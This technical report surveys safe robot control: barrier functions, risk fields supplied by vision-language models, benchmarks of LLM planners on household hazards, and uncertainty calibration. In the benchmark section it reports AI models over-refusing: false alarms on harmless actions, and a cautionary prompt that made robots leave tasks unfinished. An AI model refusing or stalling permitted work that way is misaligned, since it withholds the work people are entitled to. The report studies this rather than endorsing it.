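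Braun and Kellett prove in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* that if the unsafe region is bounded, as a post or a stove is, no smooth function of this type can guarantee what Romdlony and Jayawardhana wanted, which was to keep the robot safe and bring it to the goal from every safe starting point. Suppose a controller that responds smoothly to the robot's position could do this. Some starting points on the far side of the post would lead past it on the left and others on the right. Nearby starting points lead to nearby paths, so somewhere in between is a starting point from which the robot passes on neither side and never reaches the goal, contrary to the assumption.

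One example is a robot that can move in any direction, with a task cost equal to its squared distance from the goal. With an obstacle centred at (2, 2), the method required λ = 146,600, and robots that started on the diagonal line behind the obstacle stopped at a saddle point, though a tiny push would have freed them. With the obstacle at (2, 0) and λ = 86,000, the combined function had a false minimum behind the obstacle that trapped robots from an area of starting points. Changing λ can move or reshape such traps, but by the theorem no value can make the method work from every starting point. Braun and Kellett (2020), in *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”*, point out that the original examples therefore did not meet the method's own assumptions.

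The objection does not apply to an exact combined cost-to-go, because that function is not smooth. It has a crease along some line behind the post, where going left and going right cost the same. On the crease, the robot can pick either side and make progress. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that a quasimetric built from step costs has no false minimum, meaning that some action always leads closer to a reachable goal. Braun and Kellett likewise recommend functions with creases and controllers that can switch abruptly between sides. A network that smooths out the crease can bring the problem back.

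Smooth combinations are still possible when the unsafe region is unbounded, like the ground beyond a long cliff edge. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) cites a theorem that a single smooth function can certify both safety and arrival exactly when a strictly compatible pair of Lyapunov and barrier functions exists. A pair is compatible if every state has at least one action that satisfies both conditions.

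In *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, Wang and Krstić (2026) show how to build a control Lyapunov–barrier function from a control Lyapunov function V and a barrier value h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Whether the combination works depends on the weight given to the slope of h relative to the slope of V, and increasing that weight can make it fail. In an example with three state variables, when V = 1 and h = 2, weights below 1 or above about 1.37 work, but those in between do not.

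The weight must also grow fast enough near the edge of the safe region. Wang and Krstić prove that if the total weight accumulated on the way to the edge is finite, the combined function does not rise to infinity there and so cannot serve as a barrier. This rules out a fixed weight and one that grows like 1/√h. A weight of 1/h, which corresponds to the function V − ln h, can meet the requirement. It weights safety 10 times as heavily as progress at h = 0.1 and 100 times as heavily at h = 0.01. In a simulation with this function, the robot stayed inside the safe region and approached the goal, while a controller based on V alone crossed the edge.

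### Getting stuck behind a hard constraint

A robot that moves downhill in cost can still get stuck when a hard constraint replaces the danger cost. A widely used controller picks the smallest control action that satisfies the barrier condition and treats progress towards the goal as a soft constraint. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada prove in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) that this controller can create resting points at the edge of an obstacle, and that some of them attract the robot from nearby states.

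In their example, the goal is at (0, 0), a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3), and the task cost is 3x² + ½y². The robot gets stuck at (0, 4.5), directly behind the obstacle. Moving 0.1 sideways along the obstacle's edge raises the x term by 0.03 but lowers the y term by only about 0.015, so the robot moves back. If the task cost were ½x² + ½y², the same movement would raise the x term by 0.005 and lower the y term by about 0.015, and the robot would slide round the obstacle. In the simulation, even a robot that started well to the side, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

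Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada propose rotating the task cost as the robot approaches an obstacle, so that the slopes never line up. They prove that this removes the resting points at the edge, but *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* criticizes them for assuming, without proof, that the new set of constraints always has a solution. *Safe stabilization using generalized Lyapunov barrier function* (2024) describes another remedy, which treats the resting points as extra unsafe regions, but the designer first has to find them all. With several constraints there are more places to look, because resting points can also form where the edges of two constraints meet, as Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) show in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*.

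*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) instead uses a hybrid controller, which combines continuous control with abrupt switches, and guarantees both safety and arrival at the goal from every safe starting point. A planner that samples whole routes can also commit to one side of an obstacle if its horizon reaches past the obstacle. With a shorter horizon, every route around the obstacle may score worse than staying still, and the robot then stops behind it, as a downhill controller would.

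## How robots represent what is dangerous, and how well it works

So far, this report has assumed that danger is a known number, such as an exposure of 4 on route A. A real robot has to compute that number from camera images, a map and its instructions. The usual starting point is the distance to the nearest surface, which is enough to predict collisions, but many household accidents happen without a collision. If a robot carries a cup of water 20 cm above a plate and then 20 cm above a laptop, the clearance is the same both times, but a spill could destroy the laptop and wouldn't harm the plate.

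Suppose a robot is carrying water across a desk, and its task cost is the length of its path in metres. The direct path is 0.6 m long, half of it above a laptop, and a path around the laptop is 0.9 m long. If the danger cost counts only clearances below 10 cm, it is zero for both paths, and the robot carries the water over the laptop at every safety weight λ. If it counts metres travelled above the laptop with a liquid, the direct path has a danger cost of 0.3, and the robot goes around at any λ above 1.

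### Clearance by type of object

The simplest improvement is to give each type of object its own clearance. *CoSMO* (2026) defines a function that takes an object's label and returns the minimum distance the robot must keep from that object. A designer might require 0.1 m for a cardboard box and 1 m for a child. The labels come from a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Because these labels can be wrong, the method also puts error bounds on its map.

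Designers can also let a language model choose the clearances. The drone in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) runs a small language model once for each category of object and stores the answer, so the model does not have to run on every camera frame. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust how aggressively a robot may approach obstacles, but caps the adjustment in case the model's output is late or wrong. The cap depends only on speed and distance to the obstacle. Before the correction for speed, the cap rises from 0.2 beside an obstacle to 0.3 at 0.75 m and 0.6 at 1.5 m.

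Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested whether robots controlled by such models move more carefully near more vulnerable obstacles. They built 625 simulated kitchen scenarios in which the robot follows the same route past living things, fragile objects such as vases, or robust objects such as boxes. Their index compares the three groups in pairs, using the robot's clearance and how fast and smoothly it moves for its distance from the obstacle. The index is 1 if the robot is more careful around the more vulnerable group in every pair, and −1 if every pair is reversed. A robot that keeps 0.3 m from a box, 0.5 m from a vase and 0.4 m from a child gets two pairs right and one wrong, so it scores 1/3 for clearance.

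None of the policies consistently adapted its motion, even when the prompt included an instruction to be careful. The models could identify which obstacles needed more caution, but the robot's speed and clearance often didn't reflect this when the models chose them in the same step as writing its program. Results improved when the models chose speed and clearance in a separate step before writing the program.

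Setting a separate clearance for each type of object still doesn't solve the laptop problem, because the clearance depends only on the obstacle. The robot would keep the same distance from the laptop whether it was carrying water or a sponge.

### Risk fields for pairs of objects

*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) makes danger depend on both the object the robot holds and the objects nearby. For each pair of held and nearby objects, an AI model supplies six scores from 0 to 1, one for each direction from the nearby object, and a distance over which the danger fades. Software then divides the space around the robot into small cubes (voxels) and gives each a danger value, producing a *risk field*. The planner minimises the cost of the motion plus λ times the total danger along the path, and treats collision avoidance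 as a hard constraint.

In this combined cost, danger accumulates per metre, not per second, so holding a cup still above the laptop adds nothing.

The field also accounts for barriers. Lee and colleagues multiply the score by the straight-line distance to the object divided by the length of the shortest unobstructed path to it. They convert the result, u, to a danger value of 50u + (10⁶ − 50)u²⁰⁰, which fades as that path gets longer. Suppose a cup is 10 cm above a laptop, the score for that direction is 0.99 and the fading distance is 20 cm. With nothing between them, the danger is about 118,000. If a shelf makes the shortest unobstructed path 50 cm long, the danger falls to about 0.4.

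The formula is very sensitive to scores near 1. Before any fading, a score of 0.5 gives a danger of 25, 0.9 gives 45 and 0.99 gives about 134,000. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect on that hazard as multiplying λ by about 3,000. Lee and colleagues intend scores of 0.99 and above to mark places the robot should almost never enter, but the jump also lets the model that supplies the scores set much of the safety weight.

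In three simulated kitchen scenes, planning with the field produced paths with less exposure than planning only to avoid collisions. The robot carried a wine glass among fragile objects, water near a laptop and a banana near a hot stove. The simulator supplied the objects' positions and people supplied their labels, so these tests did not show whether the robot would recognise the hazards itself.

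### From an instruction to a safer path

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also recognizes hazards. The system takes an instruction, such as "move the cup of coffee next to the laptop", and one image from a camera that also measures depth. A vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, first decides whether to reject the task. For example, it should reject putting a metal cup in a microwave, because no path makes that safe.

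If the model accepts the task, it lists the hazards by calling predefined functions. In the coffee example, the calls specify the cup, the laptop, the danger of a spill and the relation "avoid above". The other available relations are below, inside, between and collision.

A second model finds the cup and the laptop in the image, and the depth measurements turn their pixels into points in space. For "avoid above", the software extends the laptop's points upwards into a pillar. It counts the points in each voxel and smooths the counts into a density ρ, then computes

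Γ = 1 + ln(ρ_ref/ρ)/κ

where ρ_ref is the density at the edge of the hazard and κ controls how far its influence reaches. Γ is 1 at the edge, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside. With κ = 1, a point with twice the reference density has a Γ of about 0.3, and a point with half the reference density has a Γ of about 1.7. The software evaluates Γ at several points on a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, so that the cup's rim cannot enter the pillar unnoticed.

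A controller then bends the robot's planned motion around the region. This controller is a filter and has no λ. A designer who wanted a weighted cost instead could use the hinge penalty λ × max(0, 1 − Γ).

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared the system with three alternatives in simulation. One gave the model only the instruction, another replaced the image with a written description, and the third avoided collisions without reasoning about hazards. They ran each task in ten random layouts, three times per layout. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot finished the task without entering a hazardous region.

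| Method | Drawer and plant | Cup and laptop | Dripping steak | Average of three hazard-free tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0 | 46.7 | 0 | 75.6 |
| Written description | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 66.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Image and risk field | 80.0 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 97.0 |

The system averages 81.4% across all tasks, including the hazard-free ones, but 66% on the three hazardous tasks. In the steak task, the robot failed to finish in 24% of runs and finished after entering the hazardous region in another 18%. The alternatives finished every steak run, but always unsafely. On a physical arm, with five runs per task, the system finished safely five times with the cup and four times with the steak. Each alternative tested finished safely once per task.

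The predefined functions mattered most for deciding which tasks to reject. When GPT-4o had the image but not the functions, it rejected 78 of 93 runs with avoidable hazards and 49 of 90 with no hazard. When it had both, it rejected none of these runs and still rejected all 96 runs of inherently unsafe tasks.

The functions cut the share of hazards that GPT-4o missed from 25% to 7.5%, but raised the share that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed from 0.7% to 23.6%. The newer GPT-6 missed only 3.8% with the functions but cost more than four times as much as GPT-4o, so Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used GPT-4o for the robot experiments.

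### Danger scores from vision-language models

A vision-language model can also judge danger directly, without a map of hazardous regions. Designers can describe a failure in words or show the model an image of one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) prompts a model to compare how safe images are under a stated constraint. An image in which a protected object has already toppled counts as the least safe, and pushing the object with something else counts as touching it. These comparisons rank states but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so they don't provide a natural scale for λ.

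*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to assess the risk of a proposed action from an image. For example, if a power strip lies under a plant, watering the plant is dangerous but moving the strip is not. The model outputs whether the action is risky, the type of risk and the objects that cause it. Choi, Kwon and colleagues trained two small models on 15,100 image-action pairs and tested them alongside general-purpose models on 329 real images.

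The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the yes-or-no question about risk correctly 58.4% of the time, and the better of the paper's two models scored 54.3%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the images. Most of the general models' errors were false alarms, and Gemini labeled 83.3% of the harmless cases risky. When it checked plans step by step in a simulator, it caught 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its warnings were correct.

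False alarms make a danger cost less useful in a planner. If a model gives nearly every plan the same high danger score, it raises their combined costs by about the same amount, so the ranking of plans barely changes, whatever the weight λ.

The details of a warning also affect the choice of precaution. Choi and colleagues gave the models' warnings to other models that chose the robot's next action. Those models chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the type of risk and the hazard were both right, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong.

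Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether danger scores could warn a simulated car before a crash. The scores came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The car learned by trial and error, while λ, the weight on collision cost, adjusted during training to keep the average collision cost within a budget of 25. A match with descriptions of good driving earned the car a small bonus, and the average match with descriptions of danger adjusted the update to λ.

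Tetteh and Fleming call an episode catastrophic if its collision cost exceeds four times the budget. The scores lowered the rate of such episodes in one setting and raised it in another:

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Some of the improvement on the hard setting may come from the robot driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no collision cost but earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The easy setting had only three training runs per method, so its increase is also uncertain.

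On a separate racing track, Tetteh and Fleming compared the scores from 1 to 40 steps before the car touched a barrier with the scores at other times. A useful warning score should be higher before contact. If one moment before contact and one other moment are picked at random, a score with no information is higher before contact half the time. The CLIP scores were higher before contact between 15% and 49.7% of the time, so none gave a warning. They did not run this test on MetaDrive.

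The adjustment to λ averaged the scores over about 20,000 steps, which discarded their timing, so it could not have preserved a warning. It was also tiny, equivalent to lowering the budget from 25 to about 24.999. The improvement on the hard setting therefore did not come from a better safety weight.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A robot can recognise a hazard and still choose a dangerous plan. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures planning and danger avoidance separately with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 written planning tasks. Each task lists the available actions and the facts of the scene, such as a child being near the table, but not which actions are dangerous.

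DESPITE tracks danger with a hidden counter that starts at zero. Putting a knife on the table raises the counter if a child is near, but putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer does not. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter no higher than a threshold, which DESPITE sets to zero. Software can check this exactly, without relying on another model's judgment. Because the threshold is zero, a plan that might oversalt a dish fails just as one that leaves a knife within a child's reach does, so the benchmark does not measure how a model trades a small danger against a large one.

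Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best: 81.4% of its workable plans were safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To measure whether unworkable plans still avoided danger, they ran each plan as if every action were possible and checked the counter. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by about 27 percentage points but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5. The rate of safe completion was close to the product of the two shares. Larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

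Adding irrelevant actions to the task description also reduced safety. With up to 64 added, GPT-5 mini still produced workable plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 23 percentage points.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models recognize and correct hazards, such as an unattended stove or a phone in the sink, in the same simulated kitchens. Each model had to identify the hazard in a scene and, in a separate test, choose the robot's next action. Given both an image and a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of hazards but took the right corrective action for 60.1%. Qwen 3 VL 32B, an open model, identified 57.2% and corrected 19.7%. From images alone, Gemini identified 52.5% and corrected 33.1%.

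The scoring may exaggerate this gap, because a model had to choose one specific corrective action immediately. But Qwen chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard, so a general inability to plan does not explain its low score. Giving Qwen warnings from a separate safety judge raised its correction rate from 19.7% to 32.5%. The rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misused appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire hazards.

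*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both models' hazard recognition and the outcome of a simulated robot's actions. The benchmark has ten hazardous tasks that the robot can complete safely, eight hazard-free tasks and five inherently unsafe ones. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and setting 100 times and used the final state of each run to score safety and completion separately.

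In one task, the robot had to cut fruit with a person's hand nearby. GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80. In another task, the robot had to move a power strip before watering a plant. GPT-4o mini identified the electrical hazard in all 100 runs, but in 52 its first plan included putting the strip somewhere safe but left out picking it up, and all 52 ended unsafely.

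Telling a model to be careful could make the robot less useful. On four tasks, a defence prompt that stressed avoiding the risk raised GPT-4o's rate of safe outcomes from 0.66 to 0.73 but lowered its rate of safe completion from 0.59 to 0.21. The robot stayed safe more often by leaving the task unfinished. For the smaller Qwen 7B, the same kind of prompt raised safe completion from 0.19 to 0.47.

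The benchmark also gives each run a combined cost, but poorly chosen weights can give safer behaviour a higher cost. An ordinary action costs 100, a request for help costs 10,000, and a run that ends unsafely or unfinished costs another 10,000. On the two hazardous tasks near people, letting GPT-4o ask for help raised its rate of safe completion from 0 to 0.88, but its average cost rose from 10,200 to 10,750 because it often asked more than once. A planner that minimised this cost would therefore choose to cut near the person's hand without asking for help.

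These three benchmarks tested models that were no longer the newest by late 2026, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6, but only on recognising hazards and rejecting tasks, not on controlling the robot.

### Hazards missing from the danger cost

GPT-4o missed 7.5% of hazards even with the predefined functions. A missed hazard has no risk field, so it adds nothing to a plan's cost at any λ. The same is true of hazards that the representation cannot express. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' list of spatial relations cannot describe a danger that grows with time, such as food left beside a hot stove, or one that depends on what the robot did earlier. Choi and colleagues note that a camera-based judge cannot warn about a lit stove outside the picture.

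Raising λ can even make harm from an omitted hazard more likely. Suppose a robot can carry water past a stove on a 1 m path with an exposure of 0.2, or over a laptop it has not recognised on a 1.2 m path. At λ = 0.5 it goes past the stove. If a designer thinks this is too close and raises λ to 2, the robot carries the water over the laptop, because the planner assigns that path zero exposure.

Requiring the robot to stay a default distance, for example 10 cm, from every unrecognised object would reduce collisions, but it would not prevent this spill, because the robot could still carry the water 20 cm above the laptop.

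## Uncertainty about where hazards are and what the model predicts

Even if a robot's danger cost covers the right hazards, the robot may apply it to wrong estimates. Suppose a robot is carrying water past a laptop. Its map may put the laptop 10 cm from its true position. Its vision system may label the laptop as a tray, which water would not harm. Or its world model may predict that the cup stays upright through a sharp turn when it would spill.

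Extra clearance can make up for an error in a hazard's estimated position. It doesn't protect a laptop mislabelled as a tray, because a robot carrying water keeps no clearance from trays. Even with a perfect map, the robot can spill the water if its world model mispredicts the effect of a turn.

### Why searching makes errors worse

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all equally dangerous, and its danger estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is on average about 3.2 too low. With 10 plans it would be about 1.5 too low, and with 10,000 plans about 3.9. Similar plans usually have similar errors, which makes the underestimate smaller.

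A larger λ makes this worse. Suppose the task costs of the 1,000 plans are known exactly and also have a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 1, the chosen plan has a task cost about 2.3 below average and a danger estimate about 2.3 too low. At λ = 10, its task cost is only 0.3 below average and its danger estimate is 3.2 too low. The robot loses most of the available task performance and is no safer, because the plans are equally dangerous.

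In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found the same effect in the task costs of three published world models. They stopped each search after every round and ran its current plan in a simulator. In a task with two rooms and a door, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems in this way, and the other six lost at most 8%.

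The failures in the two-room task were traced to an error in the training data, where the stored positions showed half as much movement as the images. The search found action sequences that exploited the resulting mistakes. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss from 52% to 37%. In a task with a cube, nearly all the actions were already within that range, and the restriction made no difference.

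The distance between a plan's predicted end and the nearest training example did little to indicate whether the plan would fail. In random pairs of one failing and one successful plan, the failing plan's distance was larger 47% of the time in the two-room task and 46% in the cube task, no better than chance. The search had already selected plans whose predicted ends looked like the goal.

Replanning can hide the problem. CEM solved 88% of the two-room tasks when it used shorter searches and planned a second time from a new image. Replanning helps a robot that has stopped on the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo damage such as water spilled on a laptop.

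### Four ways to allow for error

Designers can add an *uncertainty penalty* to the predicted danger D:

combined cost = task cost + λ × (D + k × u)

Here u measures the uncertainty of the prediction and k is the weight given to it. A common choice for u is the disagreement among several networks trained to make the same prediction. With k = 1, a plan with D = 2 and u = 0.5 has a danger cost of 2.5, so it ranks above a plan with D = 1.5 and u = 2, whose danger cost is 3.5.

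The penalty helps only if u is larger for plans with larger errors. In the example with 1,000 plans, every estimate is equally uncertain, so the penalty adds the same amount to each plan and doesn't change which one is chosen. Networks trained on the same faulty data can also make the same wrong prediction. Success in the two-room task rose from 39% to 61% when Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors.

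A different check raised the success rate to 76%. It used a small network to infer the robot's actions from consecutive predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions did not match. Retraining the world model on corrected data gave 82%. The check brought no significant gain for the six combinations that had lost few solved problems, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Designers can also retrain the model on corrected versions of its planner's trajectories, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes.

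A planner can also replace the expected danger with the danger's CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose a robot can pass a stove, with a danger of 3 every time, or go through a doorway. In 90% of predicted futures the doorway is clear and the danger is 0, but in 10% a child is behind it and the danger is 20. The doorway's mean danger is 2, lower than the stove's 3, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 20, while the stove's is still 3. If the two routes are equally long, a planner that uses the mean goes through the doorway, and one that uses this CVaR passes the stove.

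The designer has to choose what fraction of outcomes counts as the worst. For any fraction of at least 10%, the CVaR of the doorway in this example is 2 divided by the fraction, so the planner switches to the doorway once the fraction exceeds two-thirds. CVaR also depends on the model predicting the bad outcome. If the planner samples 20 futures, there is a 12% chance that none includes the child, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0.

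A designer can instead enlarge the *safety margin*. If the robot must stay a distance b from a person, and the predicted position is wrong by at most q, the planner requires

predicted distance ≥ b + q

*Conformal prediction* sets q from held-out data without assuming a distribution of errors. With 99 held-out trials and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. The error in a new trial is then at most q with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new trial and the held-out ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If b is 0.5 m and q is 0.2 m, the robot keeps 0.7 m from the predicted position.

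Search can break this condition too. In the earlier example, the danger estimate for a single plan has a 90% chance of falling short by no more than about 1.3. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is almost certain to fall short by more than that. The designer has to calibrate on either the worst error among all the plans the search might choose or the errors in plans it did choose.

The last option is to treat any prediction that is too uncertain as a failure. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't let a route's short length compensate for its unfamiliarity.

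### Maps that keep several possible labels

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the identity of objects. The robot divides its map into cells and gives each cell a set of possible labels. If a cell could be a tree or a person, the planner uses the larger of the two required clearances.

The threshold for including a label comes from the largest labelling error in each calibration environment, taken over every cell, moment and path the robot might take. With the chosen probability, every cell's set therefore contains its true label throughout the trip, whichever path the planner chooses, so the robot reaches its goal and keeps its clearances. The guarantee requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the calibration ones. The robot must also know its own position,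 see in all directions and get a measurement from every object in range, and the objects must not move.

In practice, the study checked ten paths per environment. It used 50 simulated outdoor scenes for calibration and 61 others for testing, each with a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. The robot had to stay 4 m from the person but only 0.5 m from a tree.

| Method | Target | Every true label included | Safe arrival | Mean path |
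|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Sets from the map's own probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from the map's own probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Most failures of the two uncalibrated methods involved partly hidden objects, such as a person behind trees whom the map labelled as a tree. Sundarsingh and colleagues then changed the number and position of the trees and the lighting without recalibrating. At the 90% target, the share of scenes in which every true label was included fell to 80.3%, and the rate of safe arrivals fell to 93.4%.

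*CoSMO* drops the fixed list of labels and keeps recalibrating while the robot moves. A slower, more accurate "expert" model supplies the correct labels after a delay. If these show that a label set near the robot missed the true label, the sets grow. Otherwise, they shrink slightly. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss moves the setting that controls set size by 0.045 toward larger sets, and a success moves it by 0.005 toward smaller ones, so the changes balance when one step in ten is a miss.

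This balance holds for any sequence of scenes. With these settings, the measured error rate after T steps is within 19/T of the target, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The bound applies to the average over time, so it allows several misses in a row. It also applies to errors measured from delayed labels, and for the robot's current surroundings it loosens with longer delays and faster scene changes. If the error distribution shifts by up to 1 percentage point per step and the labels arrive five steps late, the long-run rate of clearance violations could be 15% instead of 10%, even if successive errors are unrelated.

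The safety guarantee also assumes that the expert is right, that the robot detects every obstacle, and that it has already learned the relevant labels. When no known label fits an object, *CoSMO* adds no extra clearance, so the robot treats an unfamiliar hazard the same as a harmless box.

The paper tested the method on 2,195 simulated trips through homes, ending a trip whenever the robot entered an object's required clearance.

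| Method | Reached every target | Entered a required clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle shapes only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Largest clearance for every obstacle | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| CoSMO | 13.8% | 9.8% |

Many of the other trips ended with the robot stuck. In a subset of 330 trips, 44% ended this way. When all 21 object categories required a clearance of 0.5 m, 57% did, because the clearances blocked narrow passages.

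In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, while the single most likely label was right 58.1% of the time. The robot still violated a required clearance in five trials and succeeded in 14. Covering the true label 90% of the time at each step does not guarantee that 90% of trips will be safe.

### Uncertain positions

Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *SemSafe-3DGS*, address errors in position. Their map represents surfaces as hundreds of thousands of small, blurred ellipsoids, and the blur gives a range of possible distances to each one. For every ellipsoid, the controller requires

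κ × (average of the shortest distances − robot radius) ≥ 0

The average covers only the shortest possible distances, up to a chosen fraction, so it is a CVaR for clearance. If a distance is normally distributed with a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the shortest 10% average 0.65 m. A robot with a radius of 0.3 m then has an average clearance of 0.35 m in those cases.

The positive factor κ multiplies the clearance and is smaller for objects that need more care. It cannot change the clearance's sign, so for a single ellipsoid it does not change the forbidden region. It does change how early and how strongly the controller reacts. To keep the robot farther from a child than from a box, a designer has to add distance, as the methods with label sets do.

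Without the object-specific factors, the safety rate across four simulated scenes averaged 98.75% when the controller used the shortest 10% of distances and 99.25% when it used the shortest 25%. Mollaei Khass and colleagues attribute the lower rate at 10% to that setting's greater caution, which leaves less room to move in cluttered scenes. An earlier method that constrained each ellipsoid separately reached 99.5% but took 81 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.7 and 1.6 milliseconds for these two settings. The controller takes its uncertainty from the map itself and does not calibrate it on held-out errors, so these rates carry no coverage guarantee.

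### When the robot's choices change the data

A safety margin calibrated under one plan can be wrong under the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, more strongly at close range. With a wide margin, the car stays far away and the measured prediction errors are small. A planner that recalibrates on those errors narrows the margin and drives closer, and the pedestrian then deviates from the prediction more than in the calibration data.

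The target was 90% coverage, but with this simple recalibration the predicted region contained the pedestrian in almost none of the early rounds. Coverage recovered once the margin settled. Calibrating only once gave a margin of 0.54 m, and coverage also fell to near zero.

Their remedy adds an allowance for the change of plan. Here κ is the most that the pedestrian's path can change per metre of change in the margin. When the newly measured error bound q is below the old margin r, the next margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 m instead of 1 m. Reducing the margin by 0.67 m can add at most 0.33 m to the error, which the new margin covers. In the simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed on target.

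The method needs an initial margin already known to be safe and a limit on how strongly people react to the robot. It also requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3. In a second simulation, with drones, every method avoided collisions, including the simple one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions themselves.

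Other remedies give weaker guarantees or need more information. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that converges to a stable distribution but doesn't ensure coverage after each update, and another that controls only the long-run average. Designers can also reweight the old data to resemble the new, but this requires comparing the two distributions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this comparison is hard to compute in high-dimensional spaces. The difficulty applies to latent codes, which have many dimensions.

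### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that had never entered a certain forbidden region. When the planned actions led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere.

Their safety filter, UNISafe, uses several networks that predict the next latent code. It separates disagreement among the networks from the randomness that each network expects, so that an unpredictable event the model has often seen does not count as unfamiliar. Let ℓ be a safety score that is negative for known failures, u the disagreement and ε a threshold. The filter uses the score

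min(ℓ, κ × (ε − u))

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The score is negative if the state is a known failure or the prediction is too uncertain. The filter then looks ahead, as with viable states, and overrides any action after which the robot could no longer avoid a negative score.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε from held-out trajectories. This limits false alarms by guaranteeing that, for most new trajectories like those in training, the filter flags only a small share of steps. It doesn't guarantee that the filter catches a given fraction of dangerous predictions, because the designers have no examples of the unfamiliar ones.

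In a test with a forbidden region missing from the training data, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar detected 56%. This agrees with what Tian and colleagues found, because a wrong prediction can look ordinary. Raising ε by 0.3 cut the filter's detection rate to 43%.

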